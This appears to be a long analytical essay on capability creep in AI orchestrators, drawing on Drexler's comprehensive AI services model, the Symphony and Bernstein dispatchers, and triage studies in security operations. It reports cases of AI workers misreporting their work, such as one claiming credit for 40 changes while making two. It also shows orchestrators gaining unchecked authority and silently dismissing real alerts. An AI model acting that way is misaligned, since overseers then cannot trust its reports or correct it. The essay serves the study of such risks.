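# Capability creep in AI orchestrators that dispatch bounded tasks

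## Bounded AI tasks and the orchestrator that dispatches them

An AI orchestrator is the component of an AI system that decides which tasks run, in what order, which worker takes each one, and when the work ends. The workers, called subagents, are usually language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a file system. Each subagent receives one task from the orchestrator and returns a result.

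Part of the interest in this arrangement comes from AI safety, where a long-standing worry is the unified agent, a single system that uses a broad model of the world to pursue its own connected objectives across tasks and over time. If many limited workers, each of which stops when its job is done, can together do what such an agent would do, nobody has to build the agent. However, the orchestrator must still identify jobs, prioritize them, and judge whether the workers finished them, and the people who run such systems have steady reasons to make it more capable.

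### Bounded tasks and comprehensive AI services

A bounded task has a stated success condition, an end, and limits on time, resources and scope. The usual example is language translation, which comes from Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes translation as a task that turns input text into output text in a single episode. Deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would all improve the output without widening the task. He points out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and that this would stay true at any level of intelligence. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) says the system is a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and that he would not call it an agent even if it had superhuman knowledge of the world.

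The limits in the definition matter as much as the success condition. Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be a reason to convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, since there is no point at which more machinery stops helping. If the task is instead to choose a sound move within two minutes on one computer, looking for extra hardware would only use up the time. Drexler's general argument is roughly that long-range subgoals, such as acquiring resources or preserving oneself, bring no net benefit when a task has a bounded scope and duration.

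A bounded task can still involve planning and action. In the 2018 talk, Drexler counts self-driving cars as services but also as agents, because they must plan and make decisions. A bounded task can also cause harm, since a worker with ten minutes and access to a disk can delete the wrong files in the first minute.

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's model of what happens when services of this kind cover more and more of the tasks people care about. The whole collection then has general capability, and no single general agent is necessary. The crucial service is the one that develops new services. When a customer wants something that no existing service can do, development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest an implementation, build and test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. In the 2018 talk, Drexler says that the C in CAIS does the work of the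 G in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He argues that an AGI agent would need the same functions but would contain them in one opaque system, whereas separate services let people test and replace them. He also argues that the services need not behave as a unified agent, individually or collectively.

The report predates GPT-2, an early large language model, and Drexler (2025) concedes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that he had no idea how strong and general such models would become. His separate essay on "open agencies", his term for arrangements in which different AI systems plan, criticize, act and monitor, does take account of them. It clarifies that dividing the labor does not require less capable systems, since any of the roles could go to a large, arbitrarily capable model. A bounded job description therefore doesn't limit the capability of the system that fills the job, even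 when that job is the orchestrator's.

### Goals that never finish

Translation fits the definition because it has a natural end. Much valuable work does not, such as keeping the power on in a hospital or keeping a website up. Researchers who program software agents distinguish achievement goals, which an agent drops once it has reached them, from maintenance goals, which require it to keep some condition true indefinitely. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) illustrates the difference with an imaginary Mars rover.

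The rover must explore a rock and then a canyon while keeping its battery at 30 percent or more. If the charge drops below 30 percent, it can stop all movement and science until its solar cells have recharged the battery. It can also act before that happens, by driving more slowly and postponing some scientific targets. Either response is an achievement goal with a clear end point, but the battery goal continues afterwards.

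Thangarajah and colleagues therefore use two measures of completeness for the battery goal. "Recovery complete" measures the rover's progress in restoring the charge after a lapse. "Permanently complete" measures how close the rover is to no longer needing the goal, which happens when it has explored everything on its list. The second measure can fall. When the rover has finished the rock but not the canyon, it is at 50 percent. It then finds four priority targets in the canyon, so it has finished only one item in five, and the estimate drops to 20 percent.

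Recharging requires a certain amount of computer memory, so one option is to give the rover a second maintenance goal of keeping enough memory free for recharging. Repairs use supplies, which then need monitoring too.

### Where the standing watch goes

Suppose a company wants an AI system to keep its online shop running. The shop has a few dozen servers, a database and a payment page. Monitoring programs raise an alarm when a disk is more than 90 percent full, when pages take longer than three seconds to load, or when more than 2 percent of payments fail. One worker can free disk space, another can restart servers, and a third can restore earlier versions of the software.

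"Keep the shop running" is a maintenance goal. If one capable system were given the whole goal, its job would be open-ended, and planning far ahead and securing whatever the shop might someday need would help it do that job. The services approach divides the goal into bounded tasks. When the disk alarm sounds, a worker is assigned to bring disk usage below 70 percent within ten minutes, and it may delete only old log files. The worker completes the task and shuts down.

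At that moment no worker is running, but the shop still needs monitoring. The measuring programs, their alarm thresholds, and the component that starts a worker when an alarm goes off now do that job. Just as the rover's battery goal remained after recharging ended, the goal here remains in the triggers after the repairs end, even if nobody has written it down as a goal.

Drexler thinks monitoring itself can be bounded. His report lists monitoring service quality among the model's "metalevel" tasks, along with consulting users, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources and upgrading, and it treats all of them as bounded in scope and duration. For any single job this seems right. A monitor can watch the payment page for an hour, file a report and stop. But the shop needs another monitor for the next hour, and whatever starts that monitor has taken over the ongoing job. If that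 part is bounded too, something else must start its successor, so some part that does not stop always remains.

The part of the system that keeps running can be very simple. A clock that starts a fresh monitor every hour runs indefinitely without being dangerous, so persistence alone is not much of a problem. The difficulty comes when the persistent component also has to understand what is going on, and how much it has to understand depends on its job.

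### What the orchestrator does

For the shop, the job breaks down into seven functions, in this order:

1. Detect: notice a signal. The share of failed payments passes 2 percent and an alarm sounds.
2. Triage: decide whether the signal is a real problem, what kind it is, and whether it deserves a task. The payment page may be broken, or a bank may be having an outage, or one customer may have tried an expired card forty times.
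3. Rank: put the accepted problems in order when they compete for the same time, money or workers. This is also called prioritization. Some customers cannot pay now, and a disk will be full by evening.
4. Split: turn a problem into bounded tasks. Find out which software change affected payments, restore the earlier version, confirm that payments go through.
5. Assign: choose a worker for each task and give it instructions, tools and limits.
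6. Check: compare the result with the success condition. The worker reports a repair, but the failure rate may not have moved.
7. Stop: close the problem, order another attempt, or give up and call a person.

A dispatcher is an orchestrator, or part of one, that only assigns tasks already defined and ranked. It can be as simple as a lookup table that pairs the disk alarm with the disk worker. The table works because a person made the other decisions earlier. For example, the engineer who set the payment alarm at 2 percent was doing triage in advance for the cases she could foresee.

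Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a similar division of work, modeled on large human projects. Planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets, monitoring reveals problems, and the plans change in response. AI systems can take over much of this work, but in Drexler's account humans, advised by AI systems, choose among the alternatives. That seems workable for building a factory, but an online shop's monitoring may raise several hundred alarms in a night, and few companies would pay a person to choose the response to each one.

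### The coordinating service in Drexler's own model

The orchestrator is part of the CAIS model in Drexler's 2019 report, not a later addition that engineers could remove. In the introduction, Drexler explains that combinations of specialized providers can deliver complex services, and that some of these providers supply "the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". In a later comparison with AGI agents, he adds that a fully realized version of CAIS would include a service that coordinates the others and offers a seamless interface to them, "modeling behaviors one might have attributed to aligned AGI agents".

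A customer would make one request in one window and see none of the work behind it, so she might be unable to tell this arrangement from a single general assistant. Drexler expects that work to be done by separate services, each with a limited job. He may well be right about most of them, but the coordinating service is the hard case because its job is to connect what the other services keep separate.

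Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and he lists agent-like behavior that arises from interactions among services as a subject for further study. Someone can therefore have doubts about the orchestrator and still accept nearly everything else in his model.

### Capability creep

Capability creep is the step-by-step addition of judgment, knowledge, memory or authority to a component that began by following simple rules. In the shop, the dispatcher might start as a table. One night a failed database sets off thirty alarms, and the thirty workers that start in response get in each other's way. An engineer replaces the table with a language model that reads the alarms together and looks for a common cause. Its guesses improve once it can consult the shop's technical documentation, and again once it keeps notes on earlier failures. After the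 night staff have approved all its proposals for two months, the company lets it act without approval. There was a good reason for each change, and nobody set out to build a general agent.

Drexler himself expects this sort of pressure for tactical decisions. He argues that people may hand control of them to AI systems despite the risks when reaction time and decision quality bring an advantage. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and depend less on speed, so the incentive to yield control is weak. Dispatch decisions are small, fast and numerous, so most of them would count as tactical.

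The shop's orchestrator gained judgment, knowledge, memory and authority, and any of these could have grown without the others. Judgment is the ability to decide cases that the rules leave open, such as whether thirty alarms amount to one problem. Knowledge is the information the orchestrator can use about the shop and the wider world. Memory is what it carries over from one task to the next. Authority is what it may do without asking, such as start a worker, spend money or take the payment page offline.

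Knowledge, memory and authority are separate kinds of capability, and a system can have much of one and little of another. A translation service has vast knowledge but almost no authority, and it has no memory if it handles each text afresh. Conversely, Drexler warns in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that a model specialized in orchestration "could direct enormous AI resources" with minimal capabilities of its own, which would give it great authority but very little knowledge. One of his examples of orchestration is Biomni, a biomedical research system from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He rates the system's combined abilities far above those of any part.

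Drexler also sees the separation as an opportunity for developers to filter an orchestrator's training data, restricting what it knows, and let it consult outside specialists selectively. He writes that the orchestrator would need "wisdom about what to ask or request", with the encyclopedic knowledge kept elsewhere. This gives developers real control, but only over the orchestrator's knowledge. Wisdom about what to ask is a form of judgment, and in the same essay Drexler gives the orchestrating role to large models because they are good at comprehension, holding context and high-level reasoning. Such an orchestrator could know little chemistry and still decide which chemistry work gets done. Language models already fill the role in working systems, and developers have begun to train some of them for it.

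An orchestrator must find, rank, assign and close an endless series of bounded tasks. Can it do this while remaining much simpler than the unified agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary, or does it become that agent one addition at a time? If people can keep it simple, what do they give up by doing so?

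## Rule-based dispatchers and the cases they cannot handle

A dispatcher with no judgment of its own can run a lot of AI work. In April 2026 OpenAI published a detailed design for one, Symphony, which hands software tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that the number of accepted code changes rose sixfold on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it doesn't measure the value of the changes.

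### A dispatcher with no judgment

Symphony's queue is an ordinary issue tracker, the board on which a software team lists its tickets. A ticket has a title, a status such as "Todo" or "Done", a priority number, and a list of other tickets that block it. Every 30 seconds, unless someone changes the setting, the dispatcher repeats one cycle:

1. Look at the workers already running. Stop any worker whose ticket is now closed, and any worker that has shown no activity for five minutes.
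2. Check the configuration. If it is invalid, start nothing new this time.
3. Fetch the tickets whose status marks them as active.
4. Sort them by priority number, then by age with the oldest first, then by ticket identifier.
5. Start workers on eligible tickets until ten are running.

A "Todo" ticket is eligible only if all its blockers are finished. The dispatcher keeps a private record of which tickets are unclaimed, running, waiting for a retry or released, to avoid putting two workers on one ticket.

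When a worker fails, the dispatcher waits before it tries again. After failure number n, the delay in seconds is min(10 × 2^(n−1), 300), which gives 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then five minutes every time. The formula doesn't limit the number of attempts, so if a ticket makes every worker crash, the dispatcher will keep starting new ones until somebody changes the ticket.

The time limits have a similar gap. A turn of work may last up to an hour and a session may have up to 20 turns, but if the ticket is still active when the session ends, the dispatcher can start another session about a second later. The ticket therefore has no overall time limit unless a person adds one.

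A rule-based dispatcher assigns tickets without understanding them, which sometimes leads to mistakes. Suppose there is one free slot and three tickets. A payment repair has priority 1 but must wait for a database upgrade, which has priority 3. A new banner for the home page has priority 2. Because the repair is blocked, the dispatcher starts the banner. An engineer would see at once that the upgrade should go first, since the most urgent job depends on it.

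A programmer could fix this case by adding a rule that a ticket inherits the priority of whatever it blocks. But there is no simple rule for recognizing that two tickets describe the same fault in different words, or for working out what a customer meant by a "better" checkout page.

### Matching tasks to services by similarity

Assigning tasks gets harder as the number of workers grows. A lookup table can cover the online shop's three workers, but comprehensive AI services would involve a huge and changing collection. To match tasks to services in such a collection, Drexler suggests representing both as embeddings, which are vectors (lists of typically tens to thousands of numbers) produced by a trained network. The embeddings would share one space, with each task close to the services that can perform it.

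A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and close to 0 for most pairs of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. If e(t) is the embedding of task t and e(s) the embedding of service s, the dispatcher chooses the service s that maximizes cos(e(t), e(s)).

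In a toy version, two numbers describe each worker and ticket, one for storage and one for software versions. The disk worker is at (1, 0) and the worker that restores earlier software is at (0, 1). A ticket about a disk that began to fill after an update might be at (3, 1). Its cosine similarity is 3/√10, or about 0.95, to the disk worker and about 0.32 to the other worker, so the dispatcher sends the job to the disk worker.

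Drexler proposes embeddings that encode the kind of task, its subject, the kind of output and constraints such as speed or safety. He cites a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor, which suggests that scale is manageable. He pictures each service as a tile covering part of the space of tasks. A gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built yet, and a task that falls into a gap goes to slower, costlier services that develop new services.

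However, the formula always picks a winner, even when no worker suits the task. With a third number for tax law, a letter from the tax office might be at (1, 0, 10). The disk worker scores 0.10 and the software worker 0, so the disk worker gets the letter. To prevent this, someone has to set a minimum score for a match. In the two-number version, a ticket at (1, 1) scores 0.71 with both workers. It may be one job that either could do or two jobs that must happen in a particular order, and the similarity scores don't distinguish these cases. Drexler allows for "further selection criteria" that distance does not capture well.

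Comparing vectors is arithmetic, but the network that turns a ticket into a vector has to interpret the ticket, so the dispatcher already relies on some judgment. That judgment is narrow because the network can only output a vector; it can't start work, rank tickets or create new ones.

Drexler's view that a coordinator needs little of the specialists' knowledge seems right for assigning work. It is less convincing for checking work, since a coordinator with little knowledge of chemistry may miss an error in a chemistry answer.

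### A learned manager without goals

Drexler's other example of delegation comes from inside a single neural network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that selects a few of them for each piece of input. Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used up to thousands of experts and needed to run only a handful for each example. If E₁ to Eₙ are the experts and G₁ to Gₙ the weights that the gate gives them for input x, the output is:

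y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Most experts get a weight of zero, and the computer skips them. Drexler calls the gate a "managerial component" and notes that the experts specialized during training without anyone assigning their specialties.

The gating network in a mixture-of-experts model constantly routes input to experts, but it does not pursue a goal. It converts each piece of input into a set of weights for the experts. Training shaped how it assigns those weights, but in use it has no task queue, gets no feedback on the experts' results and cannot order a second attempt.

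There is only weak evidence that the gate assigns text to experts by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an earlier test by Jiang and colleagues on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model. The choice of experts varied little across text from different kinds of source, and seemed to follow syntax more than topic. When *RouterInterp* repeated the test on a newer model, some randomly chosen experts were used much more for one kind of text, though it treats individual experts as illustrations only. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites further work in which routing matched human subject areas only weakly. The gate is therefore an example of a system that learns to delegate without having goals, but it delegates fragments of text, sorted by features that few people would recognize as jobs.

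### The Bernstein decision

Bernstein is an open-source program that coordinates AI coding agents. Its author, Alex Chernysh, first used a language model to do the coordinating, then removed it from that role. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record dated 22 March, specifies that ordinary Python code handles scheduling, assignment, retries and task tracking, without a language model. This is one project's account of itself, and the project labels its figures an anecdote with no raw data published.

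Bernstein's predecessor used a model called PAPA as its manager in a competition named rag_challenge. PAPA read status reports from 12 workers, weighed priorities and handed out tasks. It repeatedly stopped acting, and because it filled every worker's queue, the workers then ran out of things to do. PAPA's instructions included 350 lines meant to prevent this, but they did not reliably work. According to Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, the system completed more than 737 tasks in about 47 hours, but only about three of the 12 workers did real work. One worker posted 283 messages and contributed no code, and another claimed credit for 40 saved changes but had made two.

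ADR-006 gives four reasons for keeping models out:

- *Single point of failure.* When the manager stalls, everything stalls. Scheduling code can have bugs too, but a programmer can reproduce and fix them.
- *Cost.* A model manager uses tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, on decisions that produce no code.
- *Debugging.* A model's choice depends on exact wording, on everything else in its context and on chance, so a programmer can't reliably reproduce a bad decision or write a test for it.
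- *Growth.* The manager must read more as agents and tasks multiply. PAPA's context was already enormous with 12 agents, and the project expected it to be unmanageable with 30.

PAPA's stalling is weaker evidence than it looks, because PAPA ran as one very long session, and a model called afresh for each decision could not stall in the same way. Chernysh seems to have tried roughly this in an early prototype, which called a model at every scheduling step but had other faults. Bernstein (2026), in a post a week after the design record, describes three weeks of tests in which the model invented dependencies between tasks and assigned the same task to different agents on different occasions.

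The cost figures conflict. For a run of hundreds of tasks, ADR-006 gives tens of thousands of tokens and *Why Deterministic Orchestration* gives tens of millions. The post of 29 March puts coordination at 5 to 15 cents per run, and few people would redesign a system to save that amount. In *Why I Stopped Using LLMs to Schedule LLMs*, Chernysh puts it at 40 percent of all tokens. He also presents what looks like the same 47-hour run as a success for Bernstein, with 737 tickets closed. The debugging argument depends least on these numbers. It would still apply with a better or cheaper model, although it would matter less if bad decisions became rare.

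The replacement scheduler is 12 lines of Python. It takes the open tasks whose prerequisites are complete, sorts them by priority and starts as many as there are free slots.

ADR-006 still allows optional use of a language model in three places. One model can break a goal into tasks when the user has not supplied a plan. After a task passes its automatic checks, another can review the quality of the code and return a verdict of pass, revise or fail. For high-stakes changes, such as security code, a different model can verify the finished work independently. The scheduling code is not directly connected to any of these models, so it contains no hidden model calls.

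Bernstein's *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration* acknowledges the limits of the project's rule-based scheduler. The scheduler can't determine whether "add tests for the auth module" means tests of single functions, of the whole login process or both, so someone must settle that before the task enters the queue. Every task also needs clear acceptance criteria. If a worker discovers halfway through that the plan was wrong, the scheduler keeps following the old plan until a person or an agent adds new tasks or calls the planning model again. The project concedes that a model manager makes sense for small jobs, with fewer than about 20 tasks and four agents, or when the tasks are loosely structured and need creative routing.

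### Where the judgment went

Bernstein's scheduler can be 12 lines long because a planning model makes most of the decisions before the scheduler runs. The model turns a sentence like "Add JWT auth, tests, and docs" into a set of tasks with roles, priorities, dependencies and estimates of effort. Chernysh adds that it names the files each task owns and the signals that will count as completion. The same model that divides and ranks the work therefore also writes the test the system will later use to judge it. Bernstein calls this step "load-bearing" and admits that the orchestrator will faithfully carry out a bad plan, with bad results.

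In Symphony, too, the dispatcher is simple because people and workers make the difficult decisions. The table shows who does what in each system. The entries for Bernstein are based on its March 2026 documents.

| Function | Symphony | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and triage | People file tickets, and workers file some | A person states a goal or writes a plan |
| Rank | Code sorts by the ticket's priority number | The plan sets priorities and code sorts by them |
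| Split | People, or an agent whose plan people approve | A model, or a person's plan |
| Assign | Code | Code |
| Check | The worker, then usually a human reviewer | Fixed tests, then optionally a model |
| Stop | Code follows the ticket's status, which the worker usually sets | Code, after the tests |

When judgment moves to the planning step, the planning model runs once per goal and writes its plan to a file, which a person can correct before any worker starts. The planning model has no control over the work after that. PAPA, by contrast, could change its decisions at any moment, and nobody could check them before they took effect. However, the plan contains only what the model could predict at the start. Planning is also less separate from execution if the optional reviewer is on, because Bernstein lets the reviewer model send corrections back to the queue as further work.

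### How exceptions bring judgment back

Suppose the shop assigns tickets by label, so payment tickets go to the payment worker and database tickets go to the database worker. A ticket arrives about payments that are slow because of the database. The payment worker restarts the payment page, and nothing improves. The shop adds a rule that any ticket with both labels goes to the engineer on duty, who chooses a worker. She chooses well, but by autumn she is getting forty such tickets a day, and some wait for hours.

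So the company lets a language model choose the worker for tickets with two labels, and it does this well. Some tickets need both workers, one after the other. Since the model has already read the ticket, the easiest change is to let it split the job and set the order. Later the company also lets it close duplicates. A component added to choose between two workers now also splits jobs, sets their order and closes tickets. Each extension took less work than writing a new rule, and was probably safer than a bad rule. Meanwhile the engineer sees fewer unclear cases, which makes it harder for her to write better rules or notice the model's mistakes.

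Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that engineers at OpenAI could usually manage three to five Codex sessions at once before switching between them became a problem. OpenAI addressed this bottleneck with the rule-based dispatcher described above. The workers' role then widened, rather than the dispatcher's. In early versions, Codex only wrote code, while fixed programs ran the tests and submitted the changes. The team found this too restrictive, so it gave the agents tools to submit changes themselves, read test logs and respond to reviewers, and gradually replaced fixed steps with objectives. Engineers kept the ambiguous problems and those that needed strong judgment. A dispatcher can therefore stay simple while the tasks it hands out become less bounded.

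In Bernstein, judgment returned to the assignment step. In March 2026 a plain Python function chose which language model would do each task, for example a stronger one for design and a cheaper one for documentation. In his post on version 1.4, which is undated but probably later, Chernysh writes that this choice is "genuinely hard to do with static rules". Version 1.4 instead uses a contextual bandit, a learning method that tries different options and comes to favor those that have scored well in similar cases. The score is quality × (1 − cost), with cost on a scale from 0 to 1. A cheap model with quality 0.9 and cost 0.1 scores 0.81, while an expensive one with perfect quality and cost 0.5 scores 0.5. Until the system has 50 completed tasks to learn from, it uses the old kind of fixed rule.

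The bandit is far simpler than a language model, and code still decides which task runs next. But Chernysh, in *How Bernstein Routes Tasks to the Right Model*, says the router tries something other than its best-known option 20 percent of the time. The same queue can therefore be assigned different models on different days. This weakens reproducibility, which the project gave as a reason for avoiding a model manager. People can at least read the file that holds what the bandit has learned. The system can also be set to analyze its own results and propose changes to the routing rules, which agents then implement. Chernysh reports savings of about 23 percent in one post and about half in the other, both from his own runs.

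Chernysh stopped using a language model to keep queues full, which rules do well, and introduced learning for a choice that rules handled badly.

Even the newer router contains some crude rules. According to Bernstein's *Model Routing & Escalation*, the system hands a task to a stronger model if the tests fail, or if the end of the worker's output contains a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "partial implementation". A worker that wrote "I'm not sure why the old code did this, but the new version passes every test" could trigger the expensive model. Wrong output that contained no such phrase would trigger it only if a test failed.

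Steve Yegge, a software developer who built four AI-based programming tools in a year, complains in *Zero Framework Cognition* that AI coding assistants kept writing pattern-matching rules into his programs when he wanted them to send the decision to a model. His examples of such decisions are whether a worker has finished, how to categorize some output and how to rank it. If a decision is tricky to code, he gives it to a model from the start, so there is no gradual creep for anyone to notice.

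## How an orchestrator decides what counts as a problem

Symphony and Bernstein mostly let people decide what counts as a problem. The online shop can't rely on this at night, when nobody is awake to turn alarms into tickets. The orchestrator then has to choose which alarms to assign to a worker, and its designers have to decide how much of that choice to give it.

### Four levels of triage

At the lowest level, the orchestrator *applies a rule* that a person wrote. For example, it starts the payment worker if more than 2 percent of payments fail. Its only input is the failure rate, and an engineer can list in advance everything it might do.

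The next level is *judging a case*. The orchestrator reads the payment alarm, looks at logs and recent software changes, and decides whether the rise in failures is a real fault. To do this, it needs some idea of how the shop normally behaves. It also gains the authority to dismiss an alarm that the rule would have passed on. The output can be just a label. Osmani's *Human judgment doesn't leave the software* describes how Warp, a developer-tools company, sorts every incoming issue into one of four states, such as "needs-info" or "ready-to-implement". The label then triggers the next agent, so whatever picks the label also decides which work begins.

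An orchestrator that is *changing the rule* might raise the payment threshold to 3 percent because most alarms at 2 percent turned out to be false. To do this, it has to know the outcomes of weeks of earlier alarms and judge how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one fault. A single change affects every later case, including those nobody has foreseen. *Claude on call*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a mild version of this at the company. During the first few days of a new service, Anthropic's model Claude analyzes the data and incoming alerts, suggests additional rules, and adjusts those that are too broad or too narrow.

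Finally, the orchestrator may be *searching unprompted*. No alarm has gone off and nobody has told it which signals matter, so it has to understand the operation's purpose and decide for itself what to look for. The software company Elastic runs an agent called Bug Hunter that looks for bugs every day. According to Elastic's *Welcome to the agent factory*, it finds nothing on most days, and the company coaches its agents to stay quiet when they have nothing to report. Every finding must include a file path, a line number and steps to reproduce the fault. This requirement screens out imaginary bugs, but it doesn't show whether a real bug is worth fixing.

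A language model can work at any of these levels, including the lowest. Anthropic's on-call agent reads every relevant alert and compares it with written criteria. In the company's example, it pages an engineer if the error rate stays above 2 percent for more than five minutes outside a known deployment window. A few lines of ordinary code could apply that rule. What a system may dismiss or rewrite is therefore a better guide to how much judgment it exercises than whether it contains a language model.

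### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose the shop now gets 1,000 alarms a day, of which 20 are real problems. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is plausible. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that security operations centers, the teams that watch company systems for attacks, often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites studies that found false-positive rates close to 99 percent, but also industry reports of only 40 to 45 percent.

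The shop's fixed rule catches 95 percent of the real problems and wrongly flags 10 percent of everything else. It launches 117 tasks, 19 justified and 98 unjustified, so only 16 percent are justified. The shop then replaces the rule with a language model that judges each case. If the model still catches 95 percent of the real problems but wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest, about 66 percent of its tasks are justified. However, the model may also dismiss more of the real problems and catch only 80 percent of them.

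| Triage method | Tasks launched | Justified tasks | Share justified | Real problems dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 117 | 19 | 16% | 1 |
| Careful judge | about 29 | 19 | 66% | 1 |
| Careless judge | about 26 | 16 | 62% | 4 |

The two judges look nearly the same to the company. Each launches fewer than 30 tasks a day, and most of those tasks turn out to be worthwhile. But the careless judge also drops four real problems a day. No worker starts on a dropped problem, so there is no failed attempt or bill for the company to question. A false alarm does leave a record, because a worker looks into it and finds nothing.

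The company could look for the lost problems by checking the alarms the judge dismissed. The careless judge dismisses about 974 alarms a day. An engineer who reads 50 of them at random every day will find a real problem roughly once every five days, and she will be reading almost twice as many dismissals as there are tasks. The share of correct dismissals doesn't help much either, because it is 99.6 percent for the careless judge and would still be 98 percent for a program that dismissed every alarm.

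This steadily biases capability creep toward letting the orchestrator dismiss more. Each false alarm gives engineers a reason to allow it, while most of the evidence that the orchestrator dismisses too much never reaches them. Customers will eventually complain about a payment page that is down, but they are less likely to report a fault that loses one order in two hundred.

An orchestrator also has a good reason to dismiss more alarms, because acting on a false one can do harm. In the shop, a false alarm can make a worker restart a healthy server or replace working software with an older version. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to security incidents, weights a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm, since the false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm. That weighting is reasonable when a person reads the alarm.

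### How often language models dismiss real problems

Most of the controlled evidence comes from computer security, where researchers can replay a recorded attack and know which alerts belonged to it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) used a four-day recording of a company network under attack. The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. The model received one alert at a time, without supporting evidence, and had to search the surrounding records itself before either passing the alert to a person or dismissing it.

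The study compared five common ways of organizing the model's work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model makes up to three searches and answers in a single pass. Others let each search guide the next, take a majority vote among three investigations, or have the model review its own answer.

The best approach, the single pass, dismissed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2 percent. The single pass's published scores imply that it escalated 135 alerts and was right about 134 of them. With the same error rates, the shop would launch about 13 tasks a day, 12 of them justified, and dismiss eight of its 20 real problems. Anyone who evaluated the system only by the tasks it launched would think it was excellent, because they wouldn't see the problems it dismissed.

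Empty searches account for a good part of the problem. In the approach where each search guides the next, the model dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, but the models often treated it as evidence that the alert was harmless. In four of the five approaches, the model also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though dismissals needed more checking because a person would review only the escalated alerts.

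Asking the model to check its own decisions led to more wrong ones overall. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a different system, AIDA. One agent plans the searches and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. To dismiss an alert, AIDA needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 percent) and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

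AIDA's reduction in missed attacks probably came from the instructions to its first agent, which has to record an empty search as an unresolved gap, rather than from the debate among the agents. The deciding agent overturned 31 verdicts, and all 31 were false alarms, so the improvement in missed attacks must have come earlier. AIDA made 4.79 searches on average before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Designers can copy this approach to triage without building a panel of agents.

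The sample was rather easy in one respect, because two web-server detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A lookup table that escalated those two kinds of alert and dismissed the rest would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than AIDA did. Nobody would have known to write that table beforehand, but the result is little evidence of how AIDA would handle more varied attacks. AIDA missed four of the five alerts from rarer parts of the attack. It did better on a second recording with different attacks, where it missed one of 20.

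Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several on 100 alerts, half of them genuine. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognized all 50 attacks and rejected 46 of the 50 false alarms, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini got 75 of the 100 right. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, this test supplies the relevant network recording along with each alert, so the model doesn't have to decide where to look. The even mix of real and false alerts is also flattering. Claude wrongly passed 8 percent of the false alarms, which in the shop would mean about 78 pointless tasks a day beside 20 justified ones. A score of 96 percent on the test would turn into a system whose tasks are justified 20 percent of the time. (Since the 8 percent rests on four mistakes, the true figure could be quite different.)

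*SIR-Bench* estimates that experienced security analysts catch roughly 85 to 90 percent of real incidents and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. AIDA looks good by comparison, while the five ordinary approaches look bad.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar loss in a simulation modeled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model removed about 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also erased between 31 and 44 percent of the attacks, meaning that no alert about them remained for a person to read. The shop's records would not contain this kind of loss.

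Canale also tested a way to limit the damage. Ordinary code gives each alert a risk score, and any alert that scores 0.9 or more goes to a person without passing through the model. The model may close the others only when its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated worlds, 80 percent of the detected attacks went straight to people, and the model closed none of the 25 it decided on. In three new worlds, it closed four attacks. This is one author's simulation with unusually complete logs, so the exact rates may not carry over. Still, it suggests that a company can use a fallible model fairly safely if ordinary code sends the clearest cases to people.

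### Two triage agents at work

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent to investigate failures in the service that connects customers to language models. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling halfway. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had added a diagnosis to the ticket with two possible causes (a production bug or capacity scaling), the evidence, and a recommended next step. The engineer on duty read it and decided what to do.

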